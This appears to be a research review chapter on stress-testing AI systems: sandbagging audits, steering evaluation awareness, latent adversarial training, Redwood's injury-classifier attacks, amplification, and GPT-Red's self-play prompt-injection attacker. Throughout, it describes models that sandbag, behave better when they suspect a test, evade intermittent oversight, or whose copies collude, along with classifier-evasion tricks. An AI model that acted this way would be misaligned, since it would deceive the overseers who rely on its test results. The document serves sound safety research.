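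The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two and a half that coin flips would average. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three benign models was sandbagging. They put the chance that one real sandbagger was sandbagging at only 25%, and called it "the only model that should be deployed". Its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. When the auditors were allowed to fine-tune the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

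Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. It sometimes raised the sandbaggers' scores, but it was unreliable and took a surprising amount of computation. The effect was also much weaker than on models that underperform because a prompt tells them to. One possible reason is that a model following an instruction has to work out the right answer and then avoid it, while a model trained to imitate a weaker one may have just learned to answer badly. The researchers think their sandbaggers probably had little understanding that they were sandbagging, and that more understanding might make detection easier.

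Fine-tuning worked much better than noise. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on it. The auditors still missed one of the sandbaggers, partly because they ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges. Later analysis found that this training produced a large improvement. Training on tasks where a model wasn't sandbagging generally didn't remove sandbagging elsewhere, so evaluators need good examples of the task they care about.

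The same training sometimes improved the benign models too. Suppose that 5% of models sandbag, and that fine-tuning improves 90% of sandbaggers and 30% of honest models. The chance that an improved model was sandbagging is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 14\%.$$

The improvement is good evidence that the first test underestimated the model, though only weak evidence of the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training before testing for dangerous capabilities, even when no one suspects sandbagging.

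### Steering a model that suspects a test

A model could respond to a test by underperforming or by behaving unusually well. If it behaves unusually well because it recognises the test, evaluators might weaken that recognition by perturbing its activations and see what changes.

Researchers usually calculate a direction for test awareness, c, in the same way as ReFAT's refusal direction, by subtracting the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on test prompts. While the model runs, they change its activations a to

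$$a' = a + \alpha c.$$

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* covers this kind of steering in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using probes built as in a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. A second model scores how strongly each reply implies that the first model knows it is being tested.

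*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple probes on Llama 3.3 correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. This internal distinction doesn't necessarily affect behaviour, but when it does, it can make the model behave more or less safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a request it thinks has no real consequences. Steering such a model away from test awareness would make it look safer.

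A model's output is also a poor guide to what it represents internally. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving, most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being in a test. If a model acts on a suspicion it doesn't state, someone reading its output will miss that suspicion. This is the main argument for working on the activations.

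Steering isn't always more effective than prompting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model with a built-in marker, a piece of output whose frequency depends on whether the situation looks like an evaluation. Adding a line to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that said this was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Steering vectors worked less well. A line saying that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

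That comparison favours prompts for a model with no reason to distrust them. A model trying to avoid detection might take "this is not an evaluation" as a sign that it is being evaluated, but an edit to its activations doesn't depend on the model believing what it is told. None of the experiments here tests such a model.

### Evidence from system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model it is releasing. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. The section covers automated audits of behaviour, scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a test of biology knowledge.

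Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's summary, which says suppression led to "modest increases" in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic gave two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than its tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious and cautious when a real user makes a harmful request.

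Mowshowitz remarked that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to measure the same representation on real misuse attempts. If it is as active there as in tests, the second interpretation gains support, and the steered model is less cautious than the deployed one would be. If it is active only in tests, the increase is a better guide to behaviour in deployment.

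In Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, suppressing the representation of being in a test apparently raised deception more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning. The comparison between generations depends on how strongly Anthropic steered each model. An edit of the same size may be mild for one model and severe for another, so a larger rise in deception doesn't necessarily mean a larger hidden tendency to deceive.

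By the end of June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had found only modest effects on behaviour so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another card from the same year, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. Steering the model's activations partly answers that objection, provided it changes the awareness itself and not just how often the model mentions it. Mowshowitz reports that steering Opus 4.6 reduced the mentions but, in at least some cases, had little effect on unstated awareness.

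### Reading a positive result

Suppose a model normally misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but in 12% when evaluators suppress its representation of being in a test. The extra failures might reveal a tendency that the model hides in tests. But the suppression might also have damaged the model, forced the bad output directly, or removed a feature that the model needs to recognise harmful requests. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

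| Explanation | Random edits of equal size | Ability tests | A more specific check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tendency | Little effect | Little change | The misbehaviour is competent and adapts to new situations |
| Damaged model | Often a similar rise | Scores fall | Errors are incoherent or unrelated to any goal |
| Forced output | Little effect | May not change | The same output appears whatever the prompt says |
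| Lost caution | Little effect | Little change | The suppressed feature is also active on real harmful requests |

Random edits are the most common control. If evaluators try 19 random edits of the same length as the chosen one, a chosen direction that is no different from the rest has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest effect. Beating random directions is weak evidence, as it was for ReFAT's refusal direction, because it rules out only the idea that any edit of that size would have the same effect. A stricter control is an equally long edit along a meaningful but irrelevant direction, such as one that changes the topic or formality of the text.

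Evaluators also have to run ability tests with the edit in place, on tasks like the one where the model misbehaved. Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit on lost general knowledge is a sensible minimum requirement, but one multiple-choice test can miss serious damage, as it did with LAT's effect on school mathematics. On the biology test in the Opus 4.6 card, a fall in the steered model's score would suggest damage, while a rise would suggest that the model had been holding back.

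To check for forced output, evaluators can try random target strings or require one edit to work on every prompt. They can also vary the size of the edit. A hidden tendency might appear with a small edit, well before the model's writing deteriorates, while failures that begin only when the model can no longer write fluently probably come from damage. None of these checks can distinguish a hidden tendency from lost caution, so both interpretations of the Opus 4.6 result remain possible.

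A positive result can still justify action before anyone has settled on an explanation. If suppressing a single internal feature makes a model help with serious crimes, its good behaviour depends heavily on that feature. Developers then have reason to find out what could suppress the feature in real use.

### Reading a negative result

If the edit doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may have no hidden tendency, or the edit may have failed to reveal it. The direction could be wrong, the layer too early or too late, or the change too small. The model may also represent test awareness in several places, so that suppressing it in one leaves the others intact.

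Evaluators should therefore check that the edit did what they intended, and there is an easy mistake to make here. Suppose a probe measures test awareness as the projection of the activations onto a direction v of length 1. If the edit subtracts βv, the new reading is

$$v \cdot (a - \beta v) = v \cdot a - \beta.$$

Using the same direction to steer the model and to check the steering cannot show whether the steering worked, because the reading along that direction falls by β whatever happens to the model's beliefs or behaviour. A separate measure, such as the marker in the 2026 model organism, gives better evidence.

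They should also try the whole procedure on models with a known hidden behaviour. If it fails to find that behaviour, a clean result on another model means little. The auditing game tested several methods this way. Probes raised suspicion of one sandbagger on several tasks but failed entirely on the other sandbagger, and the double negatives caused false positives in a benign model. Success on planted behaviour is weaker evidence than failure, because planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find.

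### Training on one's own test

A developer who finds a failure by perturbing activations will want to train the model against that perturbation. This is latent adversarial training (LAT), and it may well improve the model, but the developer can then no longer use the same perturbation to test whether the problem is gone.

Suppose the training is equally likely to have removed the bad behaviour or only moved it to where the test can't detect it. The model passes the test in both cases, so passing leaves the odds at 50:50. Now suppose the developer has an unrelated test that the model passes 95% of the time if the behaviour was removed and 40% of the time if it was only moved. Passing this second test raises the probability that the behaviour was removed to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%.

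TAR trains a model against a simulated attacker that takes 16 fine-tuning steps. Many of Che and colleagues' attacks took 16 steps or fewer, so the model's resistance to fine-tuning came partly from being trained against similar attacks. The latent attack is likewise not independent evidence about the models that the researchers had trained with LAT, because LAT also trains models against latent attacks.

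Developers can make a test less reliable without training on it directly, by releasing whichever version of a model passes. If they train 20 bad versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The private UK AISI attack avoided this problem because the researchers who built the defences couldn't tune them to an attack they had never seen. A private test loses some of its value each time developers learn the result and change the model in response.

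This is another reason for Christiano's advice to treat a detected catastrophe as a near miss and rework the project. The failure is evidence about the process that produced the model. If a test catches about one in five such failures, finding one suggests that about four others went undetected. Training removes the detected failure, but developers learn nothing more about the others.

Taylor and colleagues' recommendation to train away possible sandbagging before capability tests is compatible with this, because the training is meant to help measure what the model can do, and a developer can train a copy. The developer can then keep the original as evidence, which matters because the researchers also want to know whether sandbagging is happening at all. Christiano's argument does, however, count against deploying the retrained copy as proof that the problem is solved.

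### What outside evaluators need

The access these tests require is harder to get than the computation. Che and colleagues counted the passes through the model needed to construct each attack, and found that the tampering attacks generally needed fewer than the prompt searches.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 | Ordinary use of the model |
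| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 | Gradients for the prompt |
| Latent perturbation | 600 | 600 | Gradients, and a way to change activations |
| Pruning | 224 | 0 | The weights |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |

Fine-tuning is the easiest tampering test to offer for a closed model, because a developer can run it as a service without handing over the weights. For steering and latent perturbation, evaluators need an interface that lets them read and edit activations at chosen layers. They need the same interface for the controls, in which they repeat the ability tests with random and irrelevant edits. To judge whether an edit is unusually large, they also need activations from ordinary use, which may involve private conversations.

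A developer could avoid giving evaluators this access by running the tests itself on their instructions. It would then see all the perturbations and could train the model against them, so evaluators would need to withhold some tests until the developer can no longer change the copy of the model being tested.

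## Human adversaries helped by tools

If a tester makes a model fail with ordinary text, then a real input can cause that failure. Such text is hard to find once the model rarely fails. The nonprofit lab Redwood Research made the first sustained attempt to reach very high reliability by giving human adversaries better tools. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which Christiano had proposed. Its models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so its numbers are out of date, but many of its problems came from the attackers and the measurements and could easily recur with larger models.

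### Injury as a stand-in for catastrophe

The system read three sentences of fan fiction and added a fourth. The new sentence was not supposed to introduce an injury to a person or animal, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death.

The task resembles Christiano's worst-case problem in some useful ways, although an injury in a story harms nobody. The failure could occur on almost any input, and no program could reliably recognise it, so people had to check for it. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the researchers might have been tempted to use an automatic checker far more often than anyone could consult humans about a real catastrophe. Injuries were also simple enough for non-experts to judge and for small models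 to learn about.

The system used a generator, a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, to propose sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters to estimate the probability that each one described an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure was a sentence that described an injury but was accepted by the classifier. Only the classifier went through adversarial training.

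### What the threshold achieved

Redwood set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the classifier accepted only sentences it rated almost certainly harmless. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the stories were barely worse. Raters comparing filtered sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered version 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so discarding some of them has little effect on quality. Ziegler expected a strict threshold to reduce quality more in tasks with fewer acceptable outputs.

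The threshold accounted for most of the system's reliability. About 2.4% of the generator's unfiltered sentences described an injury. Even before any adversarial training, filtering at this threshold reduced the rate to an estimated 0.003%, about 800 times lower.

### Three rounds of attack

The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages. In each later round, they attacked the current classifier, had people label the results, and trained a new classifier on all the data so far. To offset the added passages, they removed an equal number of ordinary ones each time, so a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

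| Adversary | Training examples | Share that labellers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors writing by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 rewording earlier attacks | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage if they believed it contained an injury and its score was below 5%. Labellers disagreed with them about more than half of the submitted passages, an early sign that many of the attacks were borderline.

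In the second round, OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrote earlier attacks with new names and details. The team discarded the versions that the classifier already caught, and people labelled the rest. Checking a passage takes much less time than writing one, so this produced more data per hour of human work. The team also tried training a language model to write its own attacks, without much success.

The third adversary was a contractor with a tool, who started from a passage describing an injury and rewrote it until the classifier accepted it. The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score, using the size of the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding. LAT's adversary uses a similar calculation to choose a perturbation, but here it only showed the contractor where to look. Clicking on a word opened a list of plausible replacements from another language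 model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The contractor had to judge whether the passage still described an injury, because the tool could find words that fooled the classifier but couldn't check this.

Ziegler and colleagues include a log of one such attack, on the classifier from the first round. At 3:27 pm, the text described a narrator who expected to search through more than a hundred bodies in a ruined building, and its score was 67%. Over the next fifteen minutes, the attacker lowered the score to 6.6%, mostly by using suggested replacements. Adding a clause by hand raised it to 11%, but more replacements lowered it, and by 3:50 pm it was 0.2%, just under that classifier's threshold. The text now had the narrator "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", which barely makes sense but still mentions the dead.

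### How much harder the classifier became to fool

To compare the classifiers, the team had contractors attack them over 14 days. Each day, each contractor got a randomly chosen classifier without knowing which one it was. Other people checked whether the apparently successful attacks contained injuries. The team divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successes to get the average time per success. A smaller experiment measured this time without the tool. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

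| Method of attack | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training therefore doubled the time per failure with the tool and multiplied it by about 2.2 without the tool. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. A conference abstract for the same work, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, 2022), still describes the increase without the tool as a tripling.

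The tool cancelled most of the benefit of the training. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, only 6 minutes longer than contractors without it had taken to fool the original. That time would have to double about 11 more times to reach 1,000 hours per failure.

The training seemed to fix weaknesses without creating many new ones. The final classifier caught most of the attacks written against earlier classifiers. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Littlewood and Strigini warned that repairs can introduce new faults, so this result is mildly reassuring. Casper and colleagues later reused the injury data in their text experiments with LAT.

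The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this is based on one researcher's judgement of a very small sample. The researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted. The worst of the ten against the original classifier implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final one implied only that a character's father was dead.

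### Too few failures to compare

The team also tested the classifiers on 100,033 new passages that nobody had written to fool them. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier and the last two each missed two of the injurious passages, and the second classifier missed three.

These counts don't directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because some story openings lead to injuries more often than others. If the classifier accepts only 5% of the sentences proposed for an opening, the system draws about 20 before one is accepted, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each passage by 1/p, where p is the estimated probability that the classifier accepts a sentence for that opening. They estimated a failure rate of 3.0 in 100,000 before adversarial training (interval 0 to 7.0) and 2.2 in 100,000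 after it (interval 0 to 5.6), and they note that even these wide intervals are probably too narrow.

Suppose the two estimates were exactly right. To distinguish them, the team would need n outputs from each system, with n large enough for the expected difference in failures to be about twice its standard error:

$$(3.0-2.2)\times 10^{-5}\,n \approx 2\sqrt{(3.0+2.2)\times 10^{-5}\,n}, \quad\text{so}\quad n \approx 3.3 \text{ million}.$$

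People would have to label more than six million sentences in total, only to detect a difference of about 26 failures.

Labelling errors would then matter too. Two labellers disagreed about 391 of the 100,033 test passages, while the final classifier missed two injuries, both in ambiguous passages. In one, a character tells Logan he "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean he was hurt or just drunk.

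Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely correspond to two ways a deceptive model might misbehave. The failure rate on ordinary data corresponds to a model that fails rarely and at random, and the difficulty of attack corresponds to one that waits for a clear sign that it has been deployed. Redwood made no measurable progress on the first measure and improved the second by about a factor of two.

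### Redwood's reassessment

The project originally aimed for a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injury. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the result fell well short of this and that the tone of the first blog post had been "too positive". One of the researchers had since used the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The sentence ends with a strange list of patrol vehicles and secret movements. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was below the threshold. The attack took about 40 minutes to find. The paper already contained a similar example with an exploding heart, which took about an hour.

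The contractors had rarely given the classifier such blatant examples to train on. They were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they moved towards cases at the edge of the definition. In a typical attack, one character's remark implies that another character slit someone's throat the day before.

The contractors also reused the same tactics. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of them, reports that euphemisms and double negatives failed, but that it worked to write that a character must press a button in time to avoid being crushed, and then that the time ran out. Poetic description also worked, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so a contractor who found a trick that worked could keep using it.

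Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of these particular attacks, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. A follow-up test also suggests that the classifier learned little from the attacks. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.2%, it accepted more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages, although labellers had judged most passages of this kind injurious. Training had raised the passages' scores enough to cross the very low threshold, but the classifier still rated them as probably harmless.

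The team would change the process by rewarding contractors for finding severe failures and retraining the classifier after each small batch of attacks. Once a trick stopped working, contractors would have to look for another, and eventually they would have to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories.

They would also choose a task that a model must be competent to fail. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, which Christiano would call a benign failure, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. The team suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because failing would require some skill at describing injuries. This would be closer to a malign failure, though it still wouldn't involve a hidden goal.

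Ziegler also wanted a safety margin. Developers could test for a narrowly defined catastrophe but train the model to avoid a wider set of cases around it. Redwood had used the wide definition for both testing and training, so every borderline case counted as a catastrophe.

The team didn't take the experiment as proof that adversarial training can't work, since poor training choices could explain the result. They moved to simpler tasks that a program could check. Redwood researchers also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, but Shlegeris and Greenblatt say in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that this work "didn't go anywhere".

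### Measuring the effort to find a failure

The experiment's most lasting contribution is probably measuring reliability by the effort needed to find a failure. At a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, someone checking random outputs would read about 33,000 of them per failure, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each. A contractor with the tool took 13 minutes. Attack time therefore revealed a difference between classifiers that testing on 100,000 random passages could not.

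However, the time to find a failure depends on who is attacking and what they count as a success. The contractors' 26 minutes was for mostly mild failures, while the researcher took about 40 minutes to find a blatant one. A classifier could also become harder to fool with borderline sentences but no harder to fool with explicit ones. Evaluators should therefore report the severity of the failures along with the time, and ideally measure the time to a severe failure separately.

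The average time per failure can also obscure the difference between discovering a tactic and repeating it. If a contractor spends five hours finding a new tactic and then uses it to produce 20 failures at 10 minutes each, the average is 25 minutes, even though the first failure took more than five hours. The average is useful for estimating the cost of training data, but the time to the first failure is more relevant for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

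Measuring how long an attack takes tends to overstate the improvement if the same kind of attack was used in training, so a fairer test would use new attackers with their own methods.

Redwood's measure may also overstate the danger in ordinary use. Contractors could write the final sentence themselves, including sentences the generator would almost never produce, so the times describe the classifier and not the whole system. The team allowed this partly because an adversarial generator might produce exactly such a sentence to get past the classifier.

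Finally, ordinary events can easily cause a failure that is very hard to find. The model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 would do extremely well on this measure until somebody published the factors, after which anyone could trigger the failure.

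## AI models as adversaries

Redwood's human attackers were slow and reused the same tricks. A language model can write attacks much faster, and developers can strengthen it with training, more computing power or help from other copies of the model. By 2026, an AI attacker from OpenAI had outperformed people in at least one kind of test.

### Amplification

Amplification makes a system more capable by combining the work of several copies of a model. The simplest case is Amp(M), a human who consults a model M. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) bases several training methods on Amp(M). For example, the human might consult M about whether a program written by an AI agent does anything dangerous, when the program is too long for the human to read.

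1. The human splits the question into 10 smaller ones, such as what a particular file does.
2. A separate copy of M answers each one.
3. The human compares the answers and asks more questions where they conflict.
4. The human combines the results into a single answer.

In imitative amplification, developers train M to give Amp(M)'s answers directly, then repeat the process with the improved M. After one round, a single copy does roughly what the human did with 10 copies of the original. In the second round, the human consults 10 of these improved copies. If every imitation were perfect, one copy after k rounds would match a tree of consultations with 10ᵏ original copies at the bottom, although the human never consults more than 10 copies per answer.

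Real copies make mistakes. If a final answer depends on 10 partial answers all being right, and each is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right about 90% of the time. With 100 partial answers, that falls to 37%. The human can have several copies check each part, but this helps only if the copies make different mistakes.

Christiano wanted to amplify both the adversary and the checker, the two roles that Amp(M) has in Hubinger's formula for relaxed adversarial training. Amplification would make the adversary better at its task. It could also keep the checker smarter than the model it judges, which matters because understanding a model's reasoning probably requires a much smarter system. Christiano suspected that researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers.

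Hubinger's overview compares two ways of adding this oversight to imitative amplification. With intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M each time the developers update the system that M learns to imitate. With relaxed adversarial training, M receives a penalty throughout training for any risk of catastrophe that Amp(M) detects. Intermittent checks may come too late, because M could become deceptive between two of them and hide it. A constant penalty could prevent M from becoming deceptive, but M might instead learn to pass the check without becoming safe.

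The overseer can also become weaker than M. Amp(M) is at least as capable as the systems M has learned to imitate, but M may find a more efficient way to do the same work and become stronger than those systems. Even an overseer stronger than M could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find.

### Shared knowledge and shared blind spots

An amplified copy of a model M, written Amp(M), should be well placed to find M's weak points because it has access to M's knowledge. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets the higher standard that Amp(M) should have more knowledge about M than M does. This is difficult because the relevant facts are mostly about M's internal structure, which M may be unable to report.

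The copies also share M's blind spots. Suppose that 5% of failures are invisible to every copy, and that each copy independently misses 10% of the others. The share that k copies all miss is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^k.$$

One copy misses 14.5% and three together miss 5.1%, but adding more copies never brings the miss rate below 5%. Hubinger considered a related safeguard in which several separately trained models must all agree before the system acts. One good model is then enough to block a bad action, but the models must still differ enough that they don't all fail together.

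*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can help attack itself. The targets were AI agents doing simulated office, telecoms and programming work. After each failed attack, a critic explained the failure and an attacker wrote the next attempt. The critic, attacker and target were always the same model. The researchers varied only whether the critic or attacker continued the target's session, which included the record of the attempt, or started a new one.

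With both roles in new sessions, 57.3% of the attacks succeeded. When the target explained its own behaviour and a separate attacker used the explanation, the success rate rose to 63.2%. The gain was larger for instructions hidden in material the agent read (49.4% to 56.8%) than for direct harmful requests (73.1% to 76.0%).

This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. The separate critic had the same weights, so the target's advantage came from the record of what had just happened, and its reasoning was an important part of that record. When the researchers removed the reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7's session before asking for an explanation, success on direct requests was 25%, compared with 42% when they left it in. An amplified overseer would therefore benefit from seeing the target's reasoning during the failed attempt, even if the overseer is a copy of the target.

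When the target also had to write the next attack, success fell to 46.2%. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, but refusals don't explain the whole drop. In one setup, GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success with direct requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging but don't treat it as proof of a motive. Ordinary safety training, which teaches these models not to help with attacks, may explain it.

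Using a separate session for the attacker solved the problem here because the reluctance depended on the context. It wouldn't help if M had a hidden goal stored in its weights, because every copy would have the same goal. The copies might then write weak attacks or approve bad behaviour without communicating.

### Attackers trained by self-play

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work of this kind as either instructing an existing model or training one with narrow goals in a few settings. The research lab Transluce later trained investigator agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The agents learned to find prompts that make a target model show a specified harmful behaviour.

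An attacker trained against a fixed target becomes less useful once developers repair the target. Self-play trains the attacker and target together. OpenAI used self-play to train GPT-Red, which mainly looks for prompt injections, instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as an email, that conflict with what its user wants.

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
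2. It picks one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and these earn no reward.
5. The defender does its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful goal is achieved. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
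7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

This is close to Christiano's original loop, with two useful additions. The defender also has to finish its task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The attacker can learn from several failed drafts before submitting one. In a separate test with an attacker that received no further training, revising drafts this way worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

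Wallace and colleagues found, as Redwood had, that the search for attacks was narrow. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on one small class of attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it also specialised and did worse against other models. The researchers therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, an attack that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to each.

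This approach encourages varied attacks but doesn't guarantee that the attacker covers every kind of failure. Because the attacker is rewarded for successful attacks, it has little incentive to look for an unfamiliar weakness until the defender has fixed the familiar ones.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. The researchers compared it with human attackers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 with one attempt did about as well as the humans, and GPT-Red did much better. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

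OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. The model also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the competition, although the grader wrongly counted one as successful.

Both results probably overstate GPT-5.6's robustness to new attackers. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and the human attacks dated from the competition, so they weren't tailored to the new model. Harder tests used types of attack and whole areas of work that the researchers had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of these attacks, depending on the test, which is still a substantial improvement.

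These are also benign failures in Christiano's sense. GPT-Red's training rewards it for making a defender follow planted instructions, so the results provide little evidence about whether GPT-Red could find a defender's own hidden goal.

### Checkers that mislabel

An automated attacker needs an automated checker, and it will exploit the checker's mistakes if that is easier than making the target fail. GPT-Red's training included rules that a program could check, and attackers often found ambiguous cases. For example, under a rule against special characters, an attacker could make the program report a violation by requesting a reply in Chinese, although the target had done nothing worrying. Wallace and colleagues added filters for other tricks, such as attacks that already contained the harmful material and only asked the target to translate it.

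Free-form answers are harder to check, and researchers usually ask another language model to judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four models and used one judge, StrongREJECT, to select the replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. On replies from one Llama model, JailJudge's score for separating harmful from harmless replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

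The headline result understates how well the judges would do on the full set of replies. StrongREJECT had already removed the replies it classified as harmless, including most of the obvious refusals, so the judges were tested on an unusually difficult set. The result still matters because published success rates depend on these difficult cases.

Even a good judge can mislead if the attacker makes enough attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. With 10,000 attempts on a perfectly safe model, the expected number of false alarms is 10, and the probability of at least one is

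$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

One attack in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts. It had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because for some harmful requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The same weakness limits an amplified checker built from copies of one model. Collecting several flagged replies for each request helps more, because at least one is then more likely to be truly harmful.

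The human labellers checked only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study gives no estimate of how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. For catastrophic failures, misses are more serious than false alarms, which waste time and distort training, because a miss makes a dangerous model look safe. An attacker may also cause such errors on purpose. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that adversarial text can manipulate AI judges, and that their resistance depends heavily on the model used as judge and the wording of its instructions.

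### Targets more capable than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first removed the attackers' safeguards by fine-tuning, so that refusals wouldn't affect the comparison. The attackers then tried to get the targets to comply with 50 harmful requests, using four methods that resemble human persuasion and up to 25 attempts at each request. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

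They measured capability with the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, their typical fitted curve is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{success}) = 1.73\,\big(\mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t)\big) - 0.79,$$

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This gives the following predictions for an attacker that scores 60%.

| Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
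| 40% | 65% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% |

Weaker attackers do worse at several stages of an attack. The 2025 paper *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* reports that when the older GPT-3.5 replaced the usual attacker, it sometimes mistook partial compliance for refusal. It also wrote prompts that were too direct, which made their intent easier to detect.

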